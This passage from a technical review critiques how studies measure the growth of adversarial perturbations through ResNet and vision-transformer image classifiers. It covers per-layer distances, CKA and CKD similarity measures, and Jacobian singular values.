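Training the cleaning network to match the clean image's class scores instead of its pixels raised accuracy on the same attacks to 69.2%, although the cleaned images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked ones did. A small difference at the input therefore predicts a correct answer poorly. The distance between class scores at the top of the network predicts it better, as expected, since those scores determine the answer.

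Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, measured five classifiers, including a 50-layer pre-activation ResNet, on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet. In all five networks, the Euclidean distance divided by the number of elements stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the last, fully connected layer. Cosine distance rose or fluctuated through the convolutional layers and mostly vanished at the last layer, except in the ResNet, where it did not fall. The ResNet's jump in Euclidean distance was also smaller than the others'.

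Part of the Euclidean jump may come from dividing by $n$. The ResNet averages its last maps to 2,048 numbers. If the last layer then has one output for each of the 200 classes, the score would more than triple from one to the other even if the typical change per activation stayed the same.

The predictions for the clean and perturbed images can still differ when the cosine distance vanishes. Suppose the scores for two classes are 100 and 101 for the clean image, and 101 and 100 for the perturbed one. The prediction changes, but the cosine distance is only about 0.00005, because the two vectors share a large common part. Adding a constant to every score changes the cosine distance but not the softmax output. Yoon and colleagues instead suggest that the ResNet's decision boundaries have a different shape from those of the other networks. Their distances alone don't show which explanation is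 right.

Steinberg and Munro tracked three attacks at ten points in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Both Euclidean and cosine distances mostly grew with depth but dipped at the output of the final linear layer, the same kind of layer where Yoon and colleagues found a jump. The two studies used different networks, images and attacks, so normalisation may not fully explain the disagreement. Still, a jump at the last layer is not reliable evidence until it also appears under a second way of scaling.

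The pattern also depended on the attack. An iterated version of FGSM produced the smoothest growth. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, succeeded on every image yet disturbed the intermediate layers least.

### A few large jumps

Yun and colleagues asked whether attacks cause sudden growth at a few points in a network, a hypothesis they call A Few Large Shifts. They record activations at a series of points and compute the squared difference per element:

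$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k}$$

Here $z_k(x)$ is the vector of activations at point $k$ and $D_k$ is the number of activations in it. The growth from one point to the next is essentially the ratio $d_{k+1}/d_k$. In full, it is

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}$$

where $\varepsilon_A = 0.0001$ prevents division by zero. If the squared difference rises from 0.02 to 0.3, $A_k$ is about 15.

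To judge which ratios are unusual, they computed the same ratios for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They pooled these ratios and set a reference bound $b_k$ for each step at the pooled mean plus three standard deviations. An image counts as exceeding its bounds if $A_k > b_k$ at one or more steps.

They tested two ResNets and two VGG networks on three image collections, which makes 12 combinations, with four attacks. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded a bound, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. For the attacked images, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios. The six ResNet combinations gave these results:

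| Network and images | Attacked images above a bound | Largest ratio's share of the sum | Usual place of the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 89.9% | Final features to class scores |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 75.8% | Final features to class scores |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 59.8% | Stage 3 to stage 4 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 84.1% | 50.8% | Stage 3 to stage 4 |
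| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 84.6% | 75.7% | Stage 3 to stage 4 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 86.2% | 71.4% | Stage 3 to stage 4 |

In the VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the largest ratio usually came at the first step, between the image and the first group of layers. The hypothesis therefore doesn't point to one vulnerable depth. A step from stage 3 to stage 4 also covers several convolutions, so its ratio can't be traced to a single block. Yun and colleagues describe the pattern as dependent on the setting.

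The share of attacked images that exceeded a bound also varied by attack, from 99.9% for PGD and 93.9% for FGSM to 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images from the last two attacks, the difference grew no faster at any step than it might under harmless changes.

The main finding is the contrast between 3.6% and 87.5%. The 3.6% is low partly because the bounds came from the same kinds of harmless change, and in any distribution at most 10% of values lie three or more standard deviations above the mean.

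### What the ratios measure

A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. Suppose $d_k$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 at one step and from 1 to 3 at another. With $\varepsilon_A$ included, the first ratio is 50 and the second is about 3, but the second step adds about 200 times as much squared difference. When $d_k$ is smaller still, $\varepsilon_A$ makes the ratio understate the growth. If $d_k$ rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, a hundredfold increase, $A_k$ is only about 9.

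The sum of the ratios is also hard to interpret, because the total growth through a network is their product. With ratios of 2, 2, 2 and 14, the largest makes up 70% of the sum, but the total growth is 112, and the largest accounts for 56% of that on a logarithmic scale. If a ratio of 14 is followed by one of 1/14, the 14 makes up over 99% of the sum even though the difference returns to its original size. The reported 70% therefore means that one ratio tends to be much larger than the others, not that 70% of the final difference arises at one step.

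The 70% also does not take the reference bounds into account. Some steps enlarge almost any difference, for example because class scores reach larger values than the features before them. Such a step could have the largest ratio for harmless changes too. Yun and colleagues report the share only for attacked images, so it is unclear how much of the concentration is specific to attacks.

They connect the ratios to the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far a layer can stretch the distance between any two inputs in a given region. For one observed pair, let $s_k$ be the Euclidean distance at point $k+1$ divided by the distance at point $k$. The constant $L_{k+1}$ then satisfies

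$$L_{k+1} \ge s_k \ge \sqrt{A_k D_{k+1}/D_k}$$

An observed jump in $A_k$ sets a minimum for the constant. For example, if $A_k$ is 50 at a stage boundary where the number of activations halves, the constant must be at least 5. The weights set a maximum for a plain ReLU layer, which can stretch a perturbation by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A singular value above 1 shows only that the layer could amplify the perturbation, since the perturbation may point in a direction that the layer shrinks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* treats such a value as a sign that the layer does amplify it.

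### Shifted, flipped and rotated images

All these distances compare activations position by position, so they overstate the difference when the content moves. Suppose one row of a feature map is 0, 0, 5, 0 for an image and 0, 5, 0, 0 after the image shifts slightly. The channel responds to the same feature with the same strength, but the Euclidean distance is 7.1, more than the original row's length of 5. The cosine distance is 1, the maximum when no activations are negative.

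If a map has simply shifted, an analyst can often move it back before subtracting. The correction is exact only if the shift is a whole number of cells, and one cell in the last stage of ResNet-50 corresponds to 32 pixels. Averaging each channel over all positions is easier. In the example, both rows average 1.25, so the distance between the averages is zero, but averaging also discards any real change in position.

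Rotation is harder, because different channels may respond to the turned object. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), turning a model of a racing car strongly changed the maps of two Inception V1 channels that respond to oriented patterns. Moving those maps back into place would not restore them. Sietzen and colleagues therefore compared class scores to measure the effect of viewing angle on ResNet-50. They took the ten highest-scoring classes for one view of an object, measured how much those scores changed across seven angles, and divided the change by the spread of all the scores. For three of four objects, the scores changed considerably more in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

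This problem affects the harmless changes that Yun and colleagues use as a reference. A crop or flip moves edges to new positions, so the difference is already large in the image itself, while an attack starts with a tiny difference. Suppose the squared difference from the clean image starts at 0.1 for a crop and 0.001 for an attack, and reaches 0.5 at the last layer in both cases. It grows fivefold for the crop and 500-fold for the attack. Part of the gap between 3.6% and 87.5% may come from these different starting points. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a cleaner reference, with its bound calculated separately from those for crops and flips.

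### The branch and the stream in a vision transformer

The change also builds up late in a vision transformer. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 pairs of clean and attacked images in ViT-B, which has 12 layers. The cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between the classification tokens of each pair stayed high in the first three layers, declined gradually over the next six and fell sharply in the last three.

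A large change at the end is expected, because the attack adjusts each image until the network's final representation nearly matches that of a chosen target image. The gradual decline in similarity before that is more informative. Islam and colleagues infer that the critical changes are already present in latent form in the early layers. That is plausible, since later layers compute everything from earlier ones, but similarity scores can't show which early changes matter.

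They also compared the tokens for individual image patches at three places in each layer. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps diverged substantially in the later layers, while the residual stream after the addition stayed more similar. They suggest that residual connections preserve some of the original input.

Arithmetic alone could produce much of this contrast. Suppose the stream holds (10, 0) for both images, and the branch adds (1, 0) for the clean image and (0, 1) for the attacked one. The branch outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but the sums, (11, 0) and (10, 1), have a similarity of 0.995. The addition leaves the absolute difference unchanged, and the similarity rises only because both sums contain the same large component. A high similarity in the stream is therefore weak evidence that a skip connection has protected anything. This also applies to ResNets whenever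 a study records branch outputs at some points and block outputs at others.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Growth through the layers is specific to attacks only if other changes of the same size grow less. Noise can match an attack by one measure of size but not another. FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has the same maximum, but its Euclidean length is about 58% as large. Randomising the signs of the attack's changes produces noise that matches both measures. Clipping the pixels to their valid range afterwards can alter the length, so size is best measured after clipping.

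*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares four kinds of noise with the same average energy before clipping. Independent noise at each pixel greatly increased several measures of rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Noise that repeats along whole rows or columns barely affected those measures, yet both kinds often caused an early collapse in the network's confidence. Comparing an attack with only one kind of noise can therefore make the attack look more unusual than it is.

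The choice of harmless changes matters just as much, because a reference of this kind covers only the variation that went into it. Yun and colleagues combined the largest $A_k$ with a measure of output stability and set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless images. When they set it using noise alone, it flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of flipped ones. When they pooled noise, crops and flips, the rates were between 4% and 6%.

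Few of these studies separate successful attacks from failed ones. Steinberg and Munro analysed only successful attacks, while Yun and colleagues included every attacked image. Yoon and colleagues also averaged over both, and the ResNet still classified 98.9% of the images in their mildest set correctly. None of the three can show that a particular growth curve goes with a wrong classification, because failed attacks might produce much the same curve, as with the propagation maps.

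The number of images matters too. Liao and colleagues averaged over 30 images, while Steinberg and Munro used at least 7,710 for each attack and plotted the whole distribution. Averages of ratios are especially unstable. If the squared difference rises from 0.001 to 0.1 for one image and stays at 1 for another, the average ratio is 50.5, but the average difference grows by about 10%. Medians or full distributions avoid most of this problem.

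### Comparing whole sets of images

The distances above compare an image with its own perturbed copy. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of a whole set of images. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row of clean activations per image and $Y$ the matching matrix for the perturbed copies. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

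where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

An equivalent way to calculate CKA uses two tables, one for the clean images and one for the perturbed images. Each table has one number per pair of images, found by multiplying their activations and adding up the products. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, so that pairs close together in one set are also close together in the other. Because the tables' size depends only on the number of images, CKA can also compare layers with different numbers of activations.

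Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, applied this similarity measure to ordinary and adversarially trained residual networks, using PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. In the ordinary networks, clean and attacked images had nearly the same arrangement in the early layers, up to a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets, but the similarity fell to near zero by the last layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers, counting normalisation and activation steps as layers.

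This fits the idea that adversarial training stops a perturbation from building up. But high similarity through most of the network did not guarantee correct answers. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones. Much of the difference between right and wrong answers must therefore arise in the last few layers, or in changes that CKA is insensitive to.

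### Changes that CKA does not register

Rotating the activations of all the perturbed images together does not change CKA. Suppose four clean images have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a perturbation turns every vector by 90 degrees, giving (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The dot products between pairs are the same as before, so CKA is 1, its maximum. Yet the cosine distance between each image's activations and those of its perturbed copy is 1, which means they are perpendicular. The first image's copy now has exactly the activations of the third clean image, so the later layers would produce the same output for both.

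CKA also doesn't measure a shift common to all images, because the calculation subtracts the averages. An attack that pushed every image in the same direction could change many answers without lowering CKA.

CKA gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little. Suppose four images have activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the second number determines the class. If a perturbation sets that number to zero for every image, the network can no longer distinguish the classes, but the CKA between the original and perturbed activations is still 0.99995. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that CKA can miss the removal of components closely tied to accuracy, but they consider their own use of it unaffected. The example suggests that their early-layer results could also mean the perturbation had already changed small but important components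 there.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding strong irrelevant noise to a representation can greatly lower its CKA with the original, even though the original content is still there. A low score alone therefore doesn't prove that a perturbation destroyed anything the network needs.

CKA is also sensitive to outliers, because its calculation squares products of activations. Suppose one of 1,000 images has a vector 100 times as long as the others and at right angles to them. If the perturbation leaves that image alone, CKA stays at about 0.99 or higher, even if the other 999 are completely rearranged. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work showing that moving a subset of points can change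 CKA almost at will without changing what the network does. Recomputing the score without the longest vectors is a quick way to check for this sensitivity.

### Too few images

CKA is too high when a layer has many activations and the researcher has few images. For two unrelated matrices of random numbers, each with $N$ images and $P$ activations, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues give reduces to

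$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

For unrelated data the size of ResNet-18's second stage, which has 100,352 activations, CKA is 0.99 with 1,000 images and 0.91 with 10,000. If the researcher first averages each of the last stage's 512 channels over all positions, it is 0.05 with 10,000 images. Real activations are correlated with each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still varies with the size of the layer. A trend in CKA across stages could therefore come partly from the shrinking number of activations.

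The inflation occurs because each table includes the product of every image with itself, which is large in both tables. Debiased CKA removes those entries and adjusts for what remains. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a value near zero then means no more agreement than chance would produce, and slightly negative values are possible.

Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the images in one of the matrices as a control. They compared the layers of ResNet-18 with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures. For one type of recording, ordinary CKA rose through the layers and was the same whether or not the recordings were paired with the right pictures. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled data. The same control can be used for perturbed images. If pairing each clean image with a different image's perturbed copy barely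 lowers the score, the score reflects little about the perturbation.

Cianfarani and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images and corrected for this bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that about ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were enough for linear CKA to give stable values across a whole collection. A version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

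### Centred kernel distance

The correction can't remove the bias entirely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists when both the images and the units are samples from larger populations. They study a related measure that does have one, at least in squared form. Where CKA takes the cosine between the two tables, centred kernel distance (CKD) takes the distance between them:

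$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \langle K,K\rangle + \langle H,H\rangle - 2\langle K,H\rangle$$

Here $K$ and $H$ are the centred tables for the two sets of activations, scaled by the number of units, and $\langle K,H\rangle$ is the average product of their matching entries. The estimator omits every term that pairs an image or a unit with itself.

They also bound how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With $M$ images and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ units, let $\epsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$. Then the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

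$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$$

The rate does not depend on how many dimensions the images have, but adding images alone soon stops helping. With 100 images and 100 units on each side, $\epsilon$ is 0.03. Using 10,000 images reduces it only to about 0.02, while doubling both images and units reduces it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of images and units about equal.

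That advice comes mainly from brain recordings, where researchers can observe only a few of the neurons. In an artificial network, they can record every unit in a layer. The theory also assumes that the two systems' units are independent samples, but clean and perturbed activations come from the same units. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to this comparison. Xiong and colleagues add that bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. It probably is close to zero in early layers, where a perturbation has hardly changed anything.

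CKD depends on the scale of the activations, so comparing it across layers brings back the normalisation problem that CKA avoids. Xiong and colleagues don't present it as a better measure, and they recommend using several measures together. CKD also doesn't detect a shared rotation, because it compares the same tables as CKA, and it is exactly zero for the four rotated images above.

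## Linear approximations of residual blocks

A distance score shows how much a perturbation grows from one block to the next, but not why the same block can enlarge one perturbation and shrink another of the same size. For small perturbations, the reason is that a block acts almost like a matrix near a given input, and a matrix stretches some directions more than others. A similar approximation helps describe what each block does to a clean image.

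### The Jacobian of a block

If a function $f$ is smooth near $x$, then for a small change $\delta$

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. An original-form residual block computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + F(x))$. The skip connection copies $x$, so it contributes the identity matrix $I$, and the branch contributes its own Jacobian $J_F$. The ReLU passes a small change on where the sum is positive and blocks it where the sum is negative, so its derivative is 1 or 0 at each activation. The chain rule combines these parts:

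$$J = \mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}'(x + F(x))\big)\,(I + J_F)$$

Suppose a block has two activations, whose sums are 0.8 and −0.4, and

$$I + J_F = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU sets the second row of the Jacobian to zero because the second sum is negative, so small input changes don't affect the second output. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.15. In a pre-activation network, no ReLU follows the addition, so $J = I + J_F$.

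The Jacobian depends on $x$, so each image has its own. In the first stage of a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, which has 16,384 activations, the Jacobian has about 268 million entries. Rothauge and colleagues avoid forming the full matrix by computing its product with one vector at a time. Standard algorithms need only these products to find its singular values.

### How growth depends on direction

The singular value decomposition describes what a matrix does to directions. It finds perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length 1, each of which the matrix turns into an output direction $u_i$ of length 1, multiplied by a singular value $\sigma_i$. The $u_i$ are also perpendicular to each other. If a perturbation has component $\alpha_i$ along $v_i$, its length after the block is

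$$\|J\delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i^2 \sigma_i^2}$$

A singular value above 1 enlarges a perturbation along its direction, a value below 1 shrinks it, and a value of 0 removes it.

Suppose a block's linear approximation has singular values 3 and 1, and a perturbation to its input has length 1. If the perturbation's component along the direction with singular value 3 is 0.1, its length grows to $\sqrt{0.01 \times 9 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 1.04$. If that component is 0.9, the length grows to $\sqrt{0.81 \times 9 + 0.19 \times 1} \approx 2.73$.

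With thousands of activations, a random perturbation has very little of its length along any one direction. The last stage of ResNet-110 has 4,096 activations, so a typical component is about 1/64 of the perturbation's length. If one singular value were 3 and all the others 1, a random perturbation of length 1 would grow to only about 1.001. *JIVE* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators, where random perturbations generally change the final image little because they lie mostly along directions with small singular values.

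*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) explains that an adversarial attack on one output follows the gradient of that output, whereas the direction a block amplifies most gives the largest total change in the outputs. The two directions can be quite different, so whether an attack aligns with the block's most amplified direction has to be measured.

### Singular values in trained ResNets

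Rothauge and colleagues measured the singular values of these linear approximations in pretrained CIFAR-10 versions of ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which have 9 and 18 blocks per stage. In ordinary blocks, a large share of the singular values were 1. The skip connection helps explain this, since a direction that the branch hardly responds to passes through unchanged unless the ReLU cuts it off. When they multiplied the skip connection by a constant, the cluster of singular values moved from 1 to that constant.

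The cluster also depends on the trained weights. Replacing a block's trained weights with random noise of the same overall size made the cluster disappear and the singular values spread out. The cluster was largest for an equal mixture of trained weights and noise, which the paper does not explain.

The blocks that shrink the maps at the start of the second and third stages had no such cluster. Neither did whole stages, whose Jacobians are the products of their blocks' Jacobians. These had a few very large singular values instead.

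For one image, they also counted the singular values of each block's Jacobian in ResNet-110. The number above 1 fell slightly through the network. The number at 1 rose through the first two stages and then dropped sharply in the third, where many more singular values were 0. Each activation that the ReLU sets to zero also sets a row of the Jacobian to zero, which forces at least one singular value to 0. The late blocks may therefore zero more activations, although a residual branch can also produce a singular value of 0 without the ReLU, by cancelling a direction.

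When they overlaid the singular values for five images, the curves nearly coincided. The block may still amplify different directions for different images, because singular values don't specify direction. For example, a matrix that triples the first activation and leaves the second unchanged has the same singular values as one that triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Checking whether the images share their sensitive directions would also require comparing the singular vectors.

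### Random and adversarial perturbations in the last stage

Rothauge and colleagues then perturbed ten images with FGSM attacks that changed the network's prediction, and with random noise of the same magnitude, and followed the perturbations through ResNet-110. At each block, they measured how much the perturbation changed the feature maps, adjusting for the maps' size. In the first two stages, both kinds of perturbation mostly grew, with the adversarial ones growing faster. In the last stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end.

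The jump occurs even though those late blocks have fewer singular values above 1, and therefore fewer directions in which a perturbation can grow. To explain it, they computed the components of the adversarial perturbation along the singular vectors of four blocks in the last stage. The component along the most amplified direction was much larger at the final block than at the earlier ones. Random perturbations showed no such alignment. The formula's predicted growth from one block to the next was also close to the actual growth.

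This explains how the perturbation grows so much at the end but not, as Rothauge and colleagues acknowledge, why it has turned towards the sensitive directions by then. The growth may simply accompany a wrong answer. All the attacks succeeded, and the last blocks of a classifier tend to move different classes apart, so an image that crosses into another class would end up far from its clean version. Comparing these attacks with failed ones of the same size would help to test this.

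The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from two closely related networks, one set of small images and one attack, with at most ten images in each plot. Rothauge and colleagues leave open whether other attacks would also disturb the final activations most.

### How small a perturbation has to be

The ReLU makes a linear approximation inaccurate when a perturbation changes the sign of the ReLU's input. Suppose the sum entering the ReLU at one activation is 0.05 and a perturbation lowers it by 0.2. The Jacobian predicts that the output falls by 0.2, but it falls by only 0.05, to 0. If the sum is −0.05 and the perturbation raises it by 0.2, the Jacobian predicts no change, but the output rises to 0.15.

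Rothauge and colleagues propose testing the code that computes the Jacobian by comparing the actual change with the predicted one as the perturbation shrinks. When the perturbation becomes ten times smaller, the actual change should also shrink about tenfold, but the prediction error should shrink about a hundredfold. The same comparison can show whether a particular perturbation is small enough for the approximation. It needs repeating at later blocks, because a perturbation that was tiny in the image may have grown too large by then.

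Predicted and actual growth matched well when measured one block at a time. Each prediction started from the perturbation that actually reached the block, so errors could not build up from block to block. A chain of 18 linear predictions may be less accurate.

### Whether deeper networks amplify more

If every block enlarged perturbations a little, a network with more blocks would be more sensitive. Tarawneh (2026) examined this in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, a study of how much numerical precision a network needs. Tarawneh added random noise to every weight matrix and to the activations inside the network, in proportion to their usual size. The amplification $G$ is the resulting change in the output probabilities per unit of noise, for very small noise.

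Consider residual blocks of the form $h + sF(h)$, where $s$ scales the branch. Noise inside a branch is multiplied by $s$ before it reaches the stream. Because the noise at different places is independent, the squared effects add up. If the stream carries each one to the output without enlarging or shrinking it, then

$$G^2 \approx G_0^2 + \kappa s^2 D$$

Here $D$ is the number of blocks, $G_0^2$ is the part that does not depend on depth, and $\kappa$ depends on the architecture and width. With a fixed $s$, $G^2$ grows in proportion to depth. With $s = 1/\sqrt{D}$, $G^2$ does not grow with depth because $D$ cancels.

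The table gives the measured exponent $\rho$ in $G \propto D^\rho$ for some of the trained networks. An exponent of 0 means that amplification does not change with depth.

| Network | Branch scale | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no skip connections | – | 0.55 |
| Fully connected, residual | $1/\sqrt{8}$ | 0.29 |
| Fully connected, residual | $1/\sqrt{D}$ | −0.06 |
| Convolutional, residual | 1 | 0.09 |
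| Convolutional, residual | $1/\sqrt{D}$ | −0.03 |
| Convolutional, residual, normalised branch input | 1 | −0.03 |
| Vision transformer, normalised branch input | 1 | −0.06 |

The fully connected networks follow the formula well. In the convolutional networks and vision transformers, amplification hardly changes with depth. An exponent of 0.09 means that eight times as many blocks raise it by only about 20%. Tarawneh concludes that training moves these networks towards slightly shrinking a perturbation that the stream was assumed to preserve. The number of blocks alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a trained network amplifies noise.

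This doesn't contradict the jump that Rothauge and colleagues observed. When random noise is multiplied by a matrix, its expected squared size is proportional to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's singular values, whereas an attack can exploit a few of the largest. Tarawneh also left the input image unperturbed and did not test batch normalization, which Rothauge and colleagues' networks use.

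Tarawneh's check for linearity is useful beyond this study. If the approximation holds, $G$ should be the same at any small noise level. In the networks trained for the study, the average difference between $G$ at 0.1% noise and at 1% noise was no more than about 6% for each architecture. Two small pretrained language models failed the check. Their $G$ was 1.56 and 1.87 times as large at 0.2% noise as at 1%, so even very small noise had effects that a linear approximation would not capture.

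### Following a perturbation through several blocks

Multiplying the Jacobians of several blocks approximates their combined effect, but the largest singular value of the result can be smaller than the product of the individual blocks' largest singular values. Suppose each of two blocks triples one of two activations and leaves the other unchanged. A perturbation can grow ninefold if both blocks triple the same activation, but only threefold if they triple different ones.

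Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact block Jacobians for three language models. They measured how concentrated the amplification is with the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The effective rank is 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.4 for singular values of 3 and 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, it was about 436 for the last block but only 6.7 for the product of all 32 blocks. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank for the whole network was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so the low effective rank comes largely from training.

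If a network amplifies a few directions a thousandfold and passes the rest through unchanged, the effective rank is low even though no direction is lost. An effective rank of 6.7 therefore supports a weaker claim than Fernando and Guitchounts's interpretation that only about seven directions survive from one end of the network to the other.

### The step each block takes on a clean image

On a clean image there is no perturbation to follow, but each block still moves the activations by adding its correction. Jastrzębski and colleagues asked which way this step points. Let $\mathcal L(h)$ be the loss the network would have if its final classifier received the activations $h$ directly. If the correction $F(h)$ is small, a first-order expansion gives

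$$\mathcal L\big(h + F(h)\big) \approx \mathcal L(h) + F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h}$$

For example, if the correction is (0.1, −0.2) and the gradient is (−1, 0.5), their product is −0.2, so the block lowers the loss by about 0.2. Applying the expansion to one block after another gives

$$\mathcal L(h_L) \approx \mathcal L(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal L(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

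Training reduces the left side, so it favours corrections whose products with the gradient are negative, meaning steps that point at least partly downhill.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring the cosine between each block's correction and the gradient. In four residual designs trained on CIFAR-10, including ResNet-110, the average cosine was negative for every block, and more negative in the later blocks.

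In the last block of ResNet-110, the cosine between the correction and the gradient was about −0.1. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the correction does tend to point downhill. But only 1% of its squared length lies along the gradient, and the other 99% lies in directions that don't affect the loss to first order. These measurements therefore don't support the conclusion that each block performs a step of gradient descent.

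The argument also concerns only the sum over blocks, so one block can raise the loss if later blocks more than make up for it. The expansion is unreliable when corrections are large. In two of the designs, which had no learned projections between stages, some early corrections were up to twice as long as the activations they were added to.

Another limit is that the gradient depends on the correct label, which the network doesn't receive. A block can at best move the activations towards an answer they already indicate, which increases the loss when that answer is wrong. This may be why the loss on training images fell steadily across the last five blocks of ResNet-110 while the loss on test images rose after the final one.

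Gradient descent applies one rule repeatedly, so Jastrzębski and colleagues also ran the last block of ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps. They had to scale down its output to stop the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five more images classified correctly. The average test loss increased.

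They then trained a ResNet-110 in which the blocks of each stage shared their weights from the fifth block onwards. This worked badly when the blocks also shared their normalization. When each repetition had its own normalization, the error was 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a ResNet-38 with about as many weights and 6.13% for an ordinary ResNet-110 with three times as many. The later blocks of a stage therefore seem to do similar but not identical work.

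### Refining one estimate or building new features

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, had already proposed that all the blocks in a stage work on the same features. In their view, the first block gives a rough estimate of each feature, later blocks improve that estimate, and a new level of features appears only at the projection between stages. This would explain why removing a block from a trained network often does little harm, since the next block still receives a usable estimate.

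They state the idea as a condition on averages. Let $a^k$ be an activation after block $k$ of a stage, and $A$ the value it is approaching. The estimates should be right on average:

$$\mathbb E\,[a^k - A] = 0$$

If this holds for two consecutive blocks, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the correction between them must average to zero over many images.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition by running 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a ResNet-50. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the earlier blocks seemed to underestimate the final values.

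An average correction of zero is a weak requirement, however. A block that adds 5 to an activation for half the images and subtracts 5 for the other half meets it, even though the block may have replaced the feature entirely. The shrinking spread is not strong evidence either. Nobody can observe $A$, and if the stage's last output is used in its place, the error after each block is the sum of the corrections still to come. If those corrections are independent and each has a spread of 1, the spread of the error falls from about 1.7 with three blocks left to 1.4 with two and 1 with one, even though no block refines anything.

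Other evidence suggests that some blocks do build new features. Longon's overwriting channels respond to one pattern before a block and a different one after it. The large early corrections that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured also look more like replacement than refinement. These corrections were less drastic in designs with learned projections, which suggests that the projections form many of the new features in those designs. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks mainly build representations and later ones refine them.

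Greff and colleagues found that adding corrections was not enough for language modeling. They compared layer types by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Residual layers scored 91.3, barely better than the 92.6 of layers without skip connections. Layers with learned gates, which can erase part of their input before adding to it, scored about 79. They infer that the task requires the network to replace some features while keeping others.

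Corrections can also stop carrying information about the image. In *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, Lagzi (2018) trained a small 15-layer residual network on handwritten digits and found that after the fourth layer the branch outputs were the same for all 200 sampled images. Adding the same values to every image can't help tell the digits apart, so most of that network's layers were not usefully refining the answer, although Lagzi relates this kind of settling to iterative refinement.

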